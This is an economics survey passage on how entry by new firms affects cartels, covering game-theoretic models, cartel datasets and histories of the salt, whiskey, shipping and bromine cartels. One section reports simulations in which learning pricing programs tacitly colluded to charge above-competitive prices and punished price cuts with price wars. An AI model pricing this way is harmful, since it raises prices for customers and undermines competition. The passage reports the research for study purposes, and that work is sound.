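Suppose the monopoly profit is 100 in the first period and grows by 5% a period, the discount factor is 0.74 and entry costs 133. At the market's initial size, two colluding firms earn 50 each, two competing firms 44, three colluding firms 33 and three competing firms 25. An outsider saves about 35 by putting off its entry cost for one period, so it enters once a period's profit reaches that amount. If it expects to share in the collusion, it enters after one period. If it expects competition, it waits seven periods, until the market is about 40% larger.

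This delay gives an incumbent a reason to cheat just before the entrant is due. If it sticks to the agreement, it earns 50 now and a third of the monopoly profit from the next period on, worth 166 in total. If it cheats, it earns 56 now, and the competition that follows keeps the entrant away for another six periods, when competing against one rival is more profitable than colluding with two would have been. Cheating is worth 196 in total, so the agreement fails.

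Vasconcelos shows that collusion can be impossible before entry even though three firms could sustain it afterwards. Three firms can hold the monopoly price once the discount factor multiplied by the growth factor reaches 4/7, or about 0.57, but the two incumbents may need a higher value to collude before the third arrives. The product is 0.78 in the example. The incumbents are most tempted to cheat in the last period before entry. Because they expect collusion to break down then, they do not collude in earlier periods either.

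Correia-da-Silva and colleagues keep the rest of the model but make the punishment harsher. After a firm cheats, the others flood the market so that the price is zero for a period. The cheating firm must also give up a sum large enough to cancel the value of all its later profits, either by wasting it, for example on useless advertising, or by paying it to the others. If every firm complies, collusion resumes. Otherwise, the punishment starts again. No firm gains by refusing, because the price is zero whatever it produces.

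Cheating now brings only the 56 earned in the first period, much less than 166. The punishment cancels everything the incumbent would have gained by delaying entry. Collusion is then easier to sustain before entry than after it, because cheating is less attractive when there are fewer firms. This is the opposite of Vasconcelos's result.

Correia-da-Silva and colleagues then compare several ways the incumbents could treat the entrant. The table applies them to the example. The last column gives the lowest product of the discount factor and the growth factor that sustains collusion under the harsh punishment.

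| Incumbents' policy | When the entrant comes | Value to each incumbent | Value to the entrant | Lowest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collude and threaten any entrant with a price war | Never | 224 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Collude until entry, then compete | After 7 periods | 205 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Compete throughout | After 7 periods | 184 | 3 | None needed |
| Collude and admit the entrant at once | After 1 period | 166 | 18 | 0.25 |

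The incumbents earn more by competing from the start than by colluding and sharing with the entrant. This holds however harsh the punishment for cheating is, because the comparison assumes that nobody cheats. But the incumbents would earn even more by colluding until the entrant arrives and then stopping. Collusion is unattractive here only if they accommodate the entrant, because accommodation brings it in six periods early.

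As in the simple model, the extra firm does not lower the price customers pay, and society bears its entry cost. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues rank competition throughout first for total welfare and immediate admission last, below successful deterrence.

A cartel could also bring the entrant in slowly. Friedman and Thisse analysed a cartel in which a newcomer starts with little more than its competitive profit and gradually becomes a full partner. The established firms earn excess profits while letting firms in, up to the largest number that could survive if everyone competed. In the growing market, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues find that incumbents prefer this to immediate admission, because they keep more of the profit and the entrant arrives later. But the entrant's small initial share gives it a stronger incentive to cheat. By the paper's formula, an equal partner needs a product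 of at least 0.25, while a firm that never gets more than a quarter of the profit needs 0.36. Mason mentions a possible real example, the failed attempts to limit oil production in the 1920s and 1930s, when smaller firms repeatedly defected because their shares were too small.

It is hard to say how severe punishments are in practice. Vasconcelos defends the milder kind, arguing that firms can easily understand it and may treat it as an industry norm. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues cite Levenstein and Suslow's finding that cartels often break down and then re-form, which fits temporary punishment better than permanent competition. But they also cite a later study by Levenstein and Suslow in which cartels that retaliated against cheating were significantly more likely to break up, whereas in the model the threat is so effective that firms never have to carry it out.

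### When firms can go bankrupt

In all these models, a firm that loses money in a price war can stay in business indefinitely. But in Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (2017), each firm has a level of financial strength that rises and falls partly by chance, and a run of low profits can force it out of the industry for good. Any firm can start a price war and keep it going until it or its rivals go bankrupt.

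Wiseman finds that very patient firms may be unable to collude if a price war can drive a firm out of the market and the firms' financial strength changes by chance. Suppose two firms can share a monopoly profit of 100 a period, and the financially stronger one has a 70% chance of surviving a price war. If the firms are patient enough, losses during the war hardly matter, so the stronger firm expects about 70 a period from fighting, compared with 50 from equal sharing. The weaker firm could offer it 70, but chance will eventually make the weaker firm the stronger one, and it will then want 70 for itself. A profit of 100 cannot give both firms 70, so the firm that is ahead attacks before it loses its advantage. If there is no entry, the price war continues until at most one firm is left.

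Greater patience usually helps firms collude, but here it also makes outlasting a rival more valuable. Punishment is also weaker because a bankrupt firm cannot retaliate. Results vary more when firms are less patient. Wiseman constructs one example in which two or four firms can collude but three cannot, and another in which two firms collude while equally strong and fight when one becomes stronger. In a third, firms cannot sustain collusion by sharing profit equally, but they can if the stronger firm takes 90%.

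Wiseman illustrates fights of this kind with the price war of 1824 to 1826 between steamboat lines running from New Jersey to Manhattan. Cornelius Vanderbilt's line at one point charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner, and its poorly funded rival collapsed. In 1903, Southern Bell bought a competing telephone company in Richmond, Virginia, for a third of its original asking price after five years of heavy losses. But bankruptcy does not always remove a competitor. In the 1880s, American courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business.

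Allowing new firms to enter can restore collusion in Wiseman's model if entry has a cost, because a group of incumbents that stays together can deter entrants that a single firm could not. Suppose that lasting control of the market is worth 1,000, entry costs 200 and all firms are equally strong. An outsider facing one incumbent has about an even chance of winning a price war, for an expected gain of 500, so it enters. Against five incumbents, its chance is one in six and its expected gain is 167, so it stays out.

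The arrangement also discourages the incumbents from attacking one another. They let new firms in whenever the cartel is below its intended size, so a member that bankrupted the others would not keep the market to itself. If a member did attack, the others would price at cost for as long as it survived. Entry makes collusion easier by reducing the gain from eliminating a partner, whereas in the simple model it only divides the profit among more firms.

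Wiseman proves that a collusive outcome of this kind exists when firms are patient enough and there are enough incumbents, but outcomes with lower prices are also possible. The proof assumes that firms set prices and have no fixed costs. With fixed costs, the industry may not support enough firms to make the threat of joint attack effective. The threat works best against outsiders with little money, and it is consistent with the behavior of the British shipping cartels that Scott Morton studied in *Entry and Predation*.

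Firms may also have less reason to fight when their products differ, because several firms can then earn more in total than any one of them could alone. In Wiseman's example of two firms at opposite ends of a market, colluding firms together earn twice what a sole survivor would, so neither gains by driving out the other. *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2000) models firms that differ and can invest, enter and leave. Wiseman notes a case from this paper in which a firm with a high-quality product cannot sustain collusion with two firms whose products are very poor.

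### Laboratory and simulated markets

In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had participants choose quantities in experimental markets with different numbers of sellers. They found some collusion in markets with two sellers and none in markets with four or more, where total output was typically around or above the level predicted for sellers who choose quantities without colluding. The experimenters fixed the number of sellers in each market, so no participant had to decide whether a high price made entry worthwhile.

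Calvano and co-authors (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran a similar test with simple learning programs that set prices. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than sellers would under competition. They answered a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually raised prices again. Adding a third and a fourth seller weakened the collusion without ending it. In another simulation, one seller entered and left the market at random.

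That last simulation shows how programs respond to a changing set of rivals, but the outsider entered regardless of the profit it could expect. It paid no entry cost and could not be deterred by a price war or attracted by a promise to share. The simulation therefore cannot show whether collusion attracts entrants, whether threats deter them, or whether an incumbent cheats to delay a rival, as Vasconcelos predicts. A test of those claims would need an outsider that observes the market and chooses whether to pay to enter. Testing Wiseman's argument would also require sellers that have limited funds and can go bankrupt.

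Pricing software could affect entry by reacting faster than people do. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, describes the argument that algorithms could punish a price cut so quickly that undercutting is no longer worthwhile. An entrant could then expect less profit from undercutting the incumbents before they responded. But Dorner cautions that simulations of collusion often use simple markets, which lack many of the problems programs would face in real ones. To cooperate in real markets, programs may need to interpret each other's actions, communicate and commit to an agreement. An entrant running unfamiliar software could make each of these harder.

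People may also have less foresight than the theory assumes. In the models, outsiders correctly predict whether incumbents will fight, and incumbents reason backward from an entry date many periods away. Martin (2017), in *Behavioral Antitrust*, reviews evidence that people's reasoning is more limited than this and discusses the implications for predation, collusion and entry. An outsider that misjudges the response may enter a market where the theory predicts it would stay out, and incumbents may then have to fight a price war they expected only to threaten.

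## What large samples of cartels show about entry

To find out how often entry ends a cartel, economists have compiled lists of past cartels and tried to establish why each broke up. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow compare three economists' counts for international cartels with their own review of detailed studies of 19 industries, including sugar, oil, potash and ocean shipping. Some industries had several cartels in succession, so the review covers 50 episodes of collusion.

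Entry was the main cause of disruption in just over a third of these episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, wars 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Secret cheating ended only three episodes.

The table lists the three economists' counts. Paul Eckbo analysed two samples and had fuller information on the cartels in the first. James Griffin sometimes gave more than one cause for the same cartel, so his figures add up to more than 54. The last column leaves out the cartels that wars, governments or other outside events ended, and gives entry's share of the rest.

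| Sample | Episodes | Entry or substitutes | Cheating or disagreement | Outside events | Entry's share without outside events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample, 1819–1964 | 23 | 6 (26.1%) | 10 | 7 | 38% |
| Eckbo, second sample, 1819–1964 | 29 | 12 (41.4%) | 17 | None listed | 41% |
| Griffin, 1888–1984 | 54 | 18 (33.3%) | 18 | 27 | 50% |
| Suslow, 1920–1939 | 71 | 11 (15.5%) | 17 | 43 | 39% |
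| Case studies of 19 industries | 50 | Just over a third | About 30% | About 25% | About half |

The share of cartel endings due to entry varies widely between samples, largely because outside events ended many of the cartels in some of them. In Suslow's sample, the Second World War alone ended more cartels than cheating and disagreement did. If cartels ended by outside events are excluded, entry accounts for between 38% and about 50% of endings in every sample. The samples cover overlapping periods and probably include many of the same cartels, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they appear.

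Eckbo and Griffin also counted cartels that lost customers to substitute products. Of the six cases in Eckbo's first sample, three involved entry, two involved substitutes, and one is unclassified. Entry alone contributed to the end of 14 of Griffin's 54 cartels. Entrants and substitutes both take sales from a cartel, but a copper cartel that loses customers to aluminium makers has no new copper producer to bring into its agreement.

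### What counts as entry

In the case studies, Levenstein and Suslow count entry as having disrupted a cartel if the members responded with punitive or predatory behaviour. They class the entrant as accommodated if the members invited it to join and collusive pricing continued. They record a bargaining problem rather than entry if the members invited the newcomer but could not agree on new quotas.

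The figure of just over a third may therefore understate the effect of entry. In the bromine industry, for example, new firms entered and the cartel accommodated them, but the cartel is classified as disrupted by bargaining problems and not by entry. If every bargaining failure in the case studies had followed entry, entry would explain about 60% of the episodes. That is surely too high, because members also quarrel over quotas when demand changes or one of them cuts its costs.

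The definition could also overstate the effect. If a cartel fought a short price war, drove the entrant out and went back to its old price, the case would still count as a disruption because the cartel had responded with predatory behaviour.

Suslow used a different rule for deciding when a cartel ended. She treated a cartel as new if its members rewrote their contract to include a significant new firm. Admitting a newcomer could therefore end an episode in her data, while in the case studies it is a sign that the cartel survived.

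Naming one main cause of a cartel's collapse is difficult. Suppose outsiders gradually take a third of a cartel's customers, and a member that can no longer run its factory at full capacity starts cutting prices in secret. Economists will blame cheating if they look only at the final months, but entry if they look at the whole history.

### Natural death and death by antitrust

Outside events matter even more in recent samples, because governments now pursue cartels much more actively. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities have convicted since 1990. The table shows why they ended.

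| Cause of breakup | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that followed from another cartel case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint to the authorities | 7 | 4.0 |
| Investigation from other sources, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growing sales by outside firms | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

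Competition from outsiders ended only 9% of these cartels. But it caused seven of the 13 collapses that were due to either outsiders or cheating, a share close to that of entry in the case studies.

The paper estimates the risk that a cartel which has lasted until a given year breaks up in that year. To separate the effects of law enforcement from those of the market, it distinguishes death by antitrust, when the authorities act without help from a member, from natural death, which covers all other causes. To estimate the risk of natural death, it counts a cartel that died by antitrust as surviving until then and drops it from the sample afterwards. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that cartels with a given characteristic face twice the yearly risk of otherwise similar cartels.

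Levenstein and Suslow count amnesty applications as natural deaths because a member has decided that colluding is no longer worthwhile, and competition from outsiders may be the reason. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, told the authorities about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but not about another in the chemical methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join and was expanding, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. An antitrust case was the immediate cause of the methionine cartel's end, but Monsanto had already made it nearly worthless, so seven is probably too low a count of the cartels that outsiders undermined.

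About 36% of the cartels tried to keep outsiders out, for example by refusing to license technology, buying up entrants or cutting prices in selected markets. The paper describes these cartels as somewhat less likely to break up, but its estimates suggest they were more likely to. Their hazard ratio ranges from 1.8 to 3.0 across all ten versions of the model for natural death, though only one estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The threat of entry, rather than exclusion, may explain the extra risk, because, as the paper acknowledges, cartels take such action only when that threat is credible. The model does not measure the threat separately, so it cannot show whether exclusion works.

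Some forms of organisation had clearer effects on how cartels ended. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short of their quotas, usually by having firms that had sold too much buy from the others. These cartels had about a seventh of other cartels' risk of ending without antitrust action. Cartels that relied on a trade association had less than a quarter of that risk, but two and a half times the risk of being ended by antitrust action. A cartel with an agreed way of adjusting its members' sales might also find it easier to make room for a new firm, although the paper does not test this.

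Cartels with a member that could not cover its interest payments faced more than three times the risk of natural death. This fits the argument by Fershtman and Pakes and by Wiseman that firms close to bankruptcy make poor partners in collusion.

### The number of members

Levenstein and Suslow found no effect of the number of members on either kind of breakup, contrary to what the simple model suggests. They say every comparable study has found the same, but their earlier survey cites two American studies in which cartels with more firms lasted longer. In one, Richard Posner found that 64% of cartels with more than ten firms lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller cartels.

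These results do not show that adding a firm is harmless to a cartel. Large groups may try to collude only when a trade association can organise them. The 2010 study also records only one membership figure for each cartel, so it cannot show what happens when a cartel grows.

A cartel's market share is more informative about outsiders. The 2006 survey reports three studies in which cartels with larger shares lasted longer.

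Havell's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels*, uses European Commission decisions from 2001 to 2011 to identify firms that joined a cartel after it had started or left before it ended. They were mostly small firms in large cartels. Cartels with more joining and leaving were less likely to break down in any given period than cartels with stable membership.

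Havell considered two explanations for frequent changes in cartel membership. If the changes were a sign of poor discipline, these cartels should have collapsed sooner. Alternatively, firms may recognise when a cartel is strong enough to survive without them, and join or leave as it suits them. The results favour the second explanation. They are also compatible with von Auer and Pham's model, in which a cartel can keep operating while some firms stay outside and compete.

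In Havell's thesis, entry means joining the cartel, and a firm that joins may have been in the industry for decades. Sometimes a firm joins soon after entering the industry. For example, the citric acid cartel set a quota for a recent entrant to the industry before telling it that the cartel existed.

The thesis counts different events from the case studies, so it does not necessarily contradict their finding that bargaining often ended collusion. If a cartel invites a newcomer and the talks over quotas fail, the firm never becomes a member, so a count of firms that joined mostly captures successful negotiations. The association could also partly run the other way, since a cartel that lasts longer gives firms more time to join and leave. Havell's results do show that many cartels can absorb or lose a small member, but they provide much less evidence about the arrival of a large and efficient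 competitor.

### Where cartels form

If entry is a serious threat to cartels, they should form more often in industries that are hard to enter. George Symeonidis (2003) tested this on 151 British industries, 71 of which had cartel agreements registered under a 1956 law. Levenstein and Suslow report that Symeonidis found collusion more likely in industries that relied heavily on plant and equipment, which he took as a sign of high entry barriers.

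Andrew Dick studied the associations that American exporters could legally form to fix prices abroad, comparing 125 industries that formed one between 1918 and 1965 with 125 that did not. These cartels tended to form where entry was slow. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, report that Dick, too, found cartels more likely in capital-intensive industries.

Capital intensity is an imperfect measure of entry barriers because it can also encourage collusion in another way. Firms with expensive plants must pay for them even when sales are low, so they have more reason to avoid a price war. Heavy spending on research or advertising can also keep newcomers out, yet Symeonidis found less collusion in industries that spent heavily on either. One possible reason is semicollusion, in which firms agree on price but still compete through research or advertising, and so gain less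 from the agreement. High entry costs alone do not seem to be enough to make collusion common.

An early study by Peter Asch and Joseph Seneca contradicts the pattern. It compared 51 large American firms that had been convicted of conspiracy or had not contested the charge with 50 randomly chosen firms. The colluding firms were less likely to come from industries with high entry barriers. But Asch and Seneca knew only that the random firms had not been prosecuted, so some of them may have been colluding too. Firms behind high barriers may also be few enough to collude tacitly and so avoid prosecution. William Kolasky, an official at the US Department of Justice, reviewed later prosecutions in 2002 and concluded that high entry barriers may help a cartel but are not essential.

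The evidence on growing markets is also mixed. Dick found more export cartels in growing markets, while Asch and Seneca found more collusion among firms with slow sales growth. Symeonidis may have explained the difference. In his data, collusion was most likely in industries growing at a moderate rate and less likely in shrinking or fast-growing ones. He suggests that very fast growth invites entry and makes the future harder to predict, which fits Ivaldi and colleagues' view of growing markets. Alexis Jacquemin and two co-authors also found that Japanese export cartels ended sooner when demand grew faster.

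A downturn can protect a cartel from entry for a while. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow describe a study by Nicolas Schmitt and Rolf Weder of the Swiss dye industry after the First World War. Schmitt and Weder argue that firms with large sunk costs may form a cartel in a slump even if entry would stop them in normal times. Outsiders will not pay the entry cost when demand is low. The cartel's profits can be lower than before the slump but still higher than they would be without collusion.

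Entry can also lead to collusion. The 2006 survey notes that many cartels formed after a fall in prices, which new firms or the merging of once-separate markets had often caused. A simple comparison of entry in colluding and competitive industries could therefore make a cause of collusion look like its effect.

### Do older cartels face more entry?

Levenstein and Suslow argue that as a cartel ages, bargaining sometimes gets easier because members gain experience, but entry becomes more likely because outsiders have had more time to respond to the high price. Their survey gives an estimate that a cartel in its tenth year was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth.

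The 81 international cartels show a similar pattern. About 30% lasted less than five years, and two-thirds of the others ended between their fifth and tenth years. But law enforcement ended most of these cartels, and it had more time to catch the older ones. The seven that outsiders ended lasted 6.4 years on average, less than those that ended through cheating or an amnesty application. These are few cases, but they don't suggest that entry is mainly a problem for old cartels.

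A new firm may also leave the industry before the cartel ends. The survey cites US data from 1963 to 1982, in which about 62% of new firms left their industry within five years and 80% within ten. Cartels in most samples last about five years or more on average, so some will outlast many of the firms that enter against them. But the exit rates are for entrants in general, and a high collusive price could help more of them survive.

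### Cartels missing from the samples

Cartels that entrants destroy quickly are the least likely to appear in a sample, because historians tend to study industries with good records and a long or eventful history of collusion. The 50 episodes in the case studies lasted 14 years on average, with a median of six. A cartel that raised its price, attracted many entrants and collapsed within months may have left no records. The case studies also leave out industries where firms never try to collude because entry is too easy. Both omissions would lead the case studies to understate how often entry ends collusion.

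Samples of legal cartels have a different bias. A group of Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, but they had their government's active support, so they may be a poor guide to how long firms can collude without official help.

Most of the recent samples consist of prosecuted cartels. Prosecutors may be more likely to catch large cartels and those run by trade associations, since more people know about them. They are less likely to catch cartels that fail quickly. Changes in enforcement can also change the sample. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang argue that stricter enforcement first causes the weakest cartels to collapse, which leaves longer-lasting ones for the authorities to discover. The average life of detected cartels can then rise in the short run even though collusion has become harder.

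Prosecution also creates a problem for the model that separates natural death from death by antitrust. The model ignores a cartel after the authorities break it up, which is reasonable if that cartel's risk of natural death was similar to that of the cartels that remain. The results are misleading if the cartels losing customers to outsiders are also the ones whose members confess, as happened with methionine.

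A larger sample does not solve these problems. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* covers 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They had five members on average, and the 490 with known dates lasted about six years. But Levenstein and Suslow have no information on why these cartels broke up. In many of the older cases, the government charged a trade association, so the number of firms is also unknown.

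A count of cartels ended by entry also leaves out entry that did not end collusion. A cartel that admitted five new firms and kept its price up until the authorities caught it would appear in the 2010 study only as one ended by antitrust action.

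## Five cartels that faced entrants

Samples of cartels can show how often entry ended an agreement, but they rarely record what it cost an outsider to enter or how the members responded, as histories of single industries often do. The five industries below differed in their barriers to entry. American salt makers never had one, and American distillers tried to buy one. British shipping lines fought entrants to keep them out, while bromine producers came to terms with a rival they could not exclude. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino controlled a material that any competitor would have needed.

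### Salt, where nothing kept entrants out

Making salt in the nineteenth-century United States took little money or skill. Producers extracted it from underground brine, which they could find almost anywhere. The technology barely changed, and large works had little advantage over small ones. Michigan's first commercial producers started in 1860, and within eight years the state supplied about a sixth of the country's salt. Many of the newcomers were lumber mills, which started making salt because it gave them a use for their sawdust and scraps.

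Canals and railways opened regional markets to distant producers, and prices fell. Producers responded by forming pools. Levenstein (1995), in *Mass Production Conquers the Pool*, counts at least 14 between 1817 and 1898. Members of a salt pool sold through a jointly owned agent, which set one price for all their salt. Some pools also gave each member a quota or paid owners to leave a furnace idle for a year.

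These salt pools sometimes raised the price, but they always broke down within a year or two. Some promised members a high price without limiting their output, and unsold salt piled up until the pools went bankrupt. Others limited output, but their members sold salt outside the pool. In every case the higher price also brought in new salt, first from producers in other regions and later from richer deposits farther west.

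The price of salt fell from 67 cents a barrel in 1882 to 23 cents in 1905, while annual output rose from 6.4 million barrels to 26 million. Levenstein's figures measure output, not the number of firms. But by the end of the century Kansas, California, Louisiana, Texas and Utah were all substantial producers, and she found only one established firm that had expanded into a new region, so most of the western salt must have come from new firms.

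The pools hoped their selling agencies would keep outsiders from reaching customers, but almost any local merchant could sell salt and buyers could easily judge its quality. Mergers at the end of the century did no better at first. The National Salt Company, formed in 1899, was bankrupt by 1902. The industry eventually became very concentrated after Morton Salt built a national brand with advertising and packaging that made salt easier to pour. Such advertising is an endogenous sunk cost, and the pools had spent nothing comparable.

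Salt fits the prediction that collusion fails where entry is cheap, but the pools had other problems too. Levenstein names four that broke up because members cheated. Small producers also distrusted pools that the largest firms controlled, and some never joined. Falling transport costs would have brought western salt to eastern customers even if no pool had raised the price. Fourteen quick failures show that salt was a poor industry for collusion, but not how many of the pools would have lasted if nobody had entered.

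### Spirits, where the trust bought out its rivals

Most American whiskey in the late nineteenth century was a blend. Distillers turned corn into almost pure alcohol, known as spirits, and firms called rectifiers mixed it with water, sugar, flavourings and a little aged whiskey. The rectifiers sold their brands to wholesalers. Spirits cost 8 to 15 cents a gallon to make and were the same from every distiller. A federal commission that investigated the industry in 1899 called the cost of a new distillery "slight", although there is some evidence that large distilleries had lower costs.

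*Exclusive Dealing and the Whiskey Trust, 1890-1895* (Troesken 1998) describes how distillers tried to control this market. The pools they formed in the early 1880s failed because new distilleries opened and the pools could not punish members that broke the rules. In 1887 the distillers created a trust, exchanging their shares for certificates and letting a board of trustees run the business. Of the 86 distilleries that eventually joined, the trust kept only 10 or 12 running. Some of the closed distilleries reopened and competed with the trust, so it began leasing their sites for up to 25 years and removing the machinery. The trust became an ordinary corporation in 1890 and bought six more distilleries. By then it made 95% of the country's legal spirits.

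Leasing old sites could not stop anyone from building on a new one, so the trust tried to deprive newcomers of customers. From the summer of 1890 it paid wholesalers a rebate of five cents, and later seven, for each gallon of spirits in the whiskey they bought. A wholesaler collected the money only after buying exclusively from rectifiers on the trust's list for six months. Rectifiers who wanted to stay on the list had reason to buy spirits from the trust. A new distillery would have had to find both rectifiers and wholesalers willing to give up the arrangement. The rebate was large compared with the price of spirits, which ranged from 10 to 30 cents a gallon before tax.

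The trust also sold below cost to force rivals to sell out, and there were explosions and fires at distilleries that had refused to join. In 1891 Chicago police arrested the trust's secretary after a federal revenue agent accused him of offering $25,000 to have a rival distillery blown up. Troesken thinks the accusation was probably true. The rival distillery sold out to the trust four months later.

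Troesken used monthly prices from 1884 to 1899 to estimate how the rebates affected the price, allowing for the price of corn, the tax on spirits and the general trend. The price fell by about 10% when the rebates began, probably because the trust wanted to draw wholesalers in. It then rose, and by December 1893 the increase had cancelled the value of the rebate. Eventually it was 10 to 15% higher than it would have been under the trust's earlier pricing. These estimates depend on extending earlier trends into the rebate years. In two of the three versions of the model, the rebate's effect is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

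The higher price attracted entrants, and the first were the trust's own customers. Martin Cook, a New York rectifier who disliked the trust's prices, joined with other large rectifiers to build a distillery, and other rectifiers and wholesalers did the same. These firms already had money and could buy their own output, so the rebates could not shut them out. Once enough dealers had left the scheme, distillers without their own wholesale business could also find buyers. By 1893 independent distilleries were opening in Nebraska, Wisconsin and Peoria, Illinois, where the trust had its headquarters.

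The trust went on buying its competitors. John McNulta, whom a court later appointed to run the bankrupt company, testified that several men sold their distilleries to the trust for shares, sold the shares and built new distilleries. In some cases the trust bought two or three distilleries from the same people.

Buyouts can attract entrants. Suppose the trust earns 100 a period, a new distillery costs 50 to build, and the trust pays 60 for it. A builder makes 10 without selling any spirits and can then start again. Buying two new distilleries a period costs the trust 120, more than its profit. When entrants earn only a share of the collusive profit, each new firm reduces what the next one can expect to earn, and entry eventually stops. With a standing offer to buy, entry can continue until the buyer runs out of money.

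The trust ran out of money. It borrowed to pay its ordinary expenses, and when the banks refused to lend more, it stopped paying rent on the distilleries it had closed. Many of their owners then went back into business for themselves. The Monarch distillery in Peoria, the largest in the world, also left the trust. The trust entered receivership in January 1895, less than five years after the rebates began.

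McNulta's testimony shows that money from the buyouts financed some of the new distilleries, but nobody counted how many. Cook and the other rectifiers built theirs to escape high prices, and would probably have done so even if the trust had never bought anyone out. If each seller had promised to stay out of the business, the repeat sales would have stopped, but other people could still have built distilleries to sell.

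Economists disagree about whether the law helped defeat the trust. Troesken gives most of the credit to competition, because the federal cases failed and the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company's dissolution only in June 1895, when it was already in receivership. *Strategic Behavior in Whiskey Distilling, 1887–1895* (2002) confirms that exclusive dealing and unusually low prices failed to deter entry, but attributes the failure to both state antitrust enforcement and market structure. The timing of the final ruling does not settle the matter, because Illinois had sued in 1893 and the case could have worried lenders and investors long before the court decided it.

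The whiskey trust had a large share of the market but surprisingly little power over price. In *Further Tests of Static Oligopoly Models*, Clay and Troesken (2003) measured market power in whiskey between 1882 and 1898 on a scale from 0 (perfect competition) to 1 (monopoly). Their direct estimate is 0.09, about the same as for eleven equal firms competing by choosing quantities. The period includes years before the trust formed and after it failed, so the estimate may understate the trust's power at its height.

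### Shipping, where cartels fought the weaker entrants

Between 1879 and 1929, cartels of British shipping lines dominated many established trade routes. Newcomers could enter these markets fairly easily. A steamship could move to another route if one proved unprofitable, so the ship itself was not much of a sunk cost, and an entrant mainly risked the money it would lose while building up a business. The cartels started price wars against some entrants and formally admitted others without a fight.

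Scott Morton's *Entry and Predation* uses the characteristics of each entrant to predict whether the cartel would fight it or let it in. The cartels tended to fight shipping lines that were smaller, less experienced or poorly funded, or that entered when trade was bad. This supports the idea that incumbents start a price war when they expect to outlast the entrant. A well-funded line could have made a price war long and expensive, so the cartel did better to let it in and share the trade.

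Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that the cartels were 40% less likely to fight an entrant whose owner had high social status. Status may have indicated wealth that the company's own accounts did not show, which would have helped the entrant survive a longer war. The members may also have expected such an owner to keep an agreement once admitted.

Shipping offers the best evidence of the five on how cartels choose between fighting and sharing, because the same kind of cartel faced many entrants over 50 years. But the study includes only lines that entered, so it cannot show how much entry the threat of a price war prevented. Weak lines kept entering even though the cartels tended to fight them, either because they misjudged the danger or because they thought the possible profit was worth the risk.

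### Bromine, where the cartels and Dow came to terms

Producers extracted bromine from the same kind of brine as salt. Most bromine went into potassium bromide, a sedative. Until 1892 every American bromine producer also made salt. In bromine, many of the same families tried to collude a second time, and this attempt worked much better than the first.

The main difference was how the product reached customers. Druggists could not judge the purity of a bromide, so they relied on the reputation of the firm that sold it. Two national distributors, Mallinckrodt in St. Louis and Powers & Weightman in Philadelphia, sold most bromides. In 1885 nearly all the bromine producers agreed to sell only to a new pool, which resold almost everything to these two firms. The distributors jointly set the price of potassium bromide, which rose from 26.5 cents a pound at the end of 1884 to 34 cents the following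 March. *Vertical Restraints in the Bromine Cartel*, an earlier study of the industry, found that the distributors bought up excess stocks to hold up the price, then used those stocks as a threat against cheating and new entry.

The first outside challenge came in 1886, when German producers, who had a cartel of their own, began selling in the United States at just below the pool's price. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*, reports that the two cartels agreed after 22 weeks to stay out of each other's markets. A misunderstanding over this agreement set off another short price war in 1888.

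The next challenger came from inside the United States. Herbert Dow, a chemist, had invented a way to extract bromine with electricity and turn it into bromide in one continuous process. His first company failed in 1891 without selling any bromine. His second, the Midland Chemical Company, made potassium bromide for about 8 cents a pound, while the pool's producers spent about 16.6 cents. It still could not find buyers, even at 60% of the market price, because wholesale druggists did not want an unknown brand. After two difficult years, Midland gave in and agreed in 1894 to sell all its output, up to 100,000 pounds a year, to the pool's two distributors.

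Joining the pool rescued Midland. It paid its first dividends immediately after signing, and from 1894 to 1900 it paid shareholders between 12% and 40% a year on the face value of their shares. It also built a better plant, hired chemists and developed new products. In 1900 it merged into the Dow Chemical Company. By 1902 the distributors had raised Dow's quota to 225,000 pounds and were willing to raise it again, but Dow wanted its own customers and reputation. It signed contracts with two rival distributors, Rosengarten and Merck, and the pool ended.

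The price then fell from 44 cents to 25 in six weeks, before Dow and Mallinckrodt agreed not to undercut each other. That year Dow also promised the German cartel that it would not export bromides to Europe, and the Germans promised to stay out of the United States. Dow soon began exporting in secret. In 1905 the Germans retaliated by offering bromides in New York at half the market price, which started a price war that lasted almost four years.

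| Period | Arrangement | Price of potassium bromide, cents per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1885–1891 | First American pool | 34 on average |
| 1891–1892 | Price war over the terms of a new pool | 25 on average |
| 1892–1902 | Second pool, joined in practice by Midland from 1894 | 41 on average |
| 1902–1905 | Informal cooperation between Dow and Mallinckrodt | 29 on average |
| 1905–1908 | Price war between Dow and the German cartel | 13 at the lowest |
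| 1908–1914 | Agreement between Dow and the German cartel | 29.5 on average |

At the end of 1907 Herbert Dow told his directors that the company might have sold 500,000 pounds a year at 24 cents if it had stayed with the old distributors. Instead it was selling a million pounds, while the published price averaged 14 cents. If a pound still cost 8 cents to make, staying would have brought in about $80,000 a year above production costs, against about $60,000 from fighting. On this rough calculation, the war was worthwhile only if it led to better terms later.

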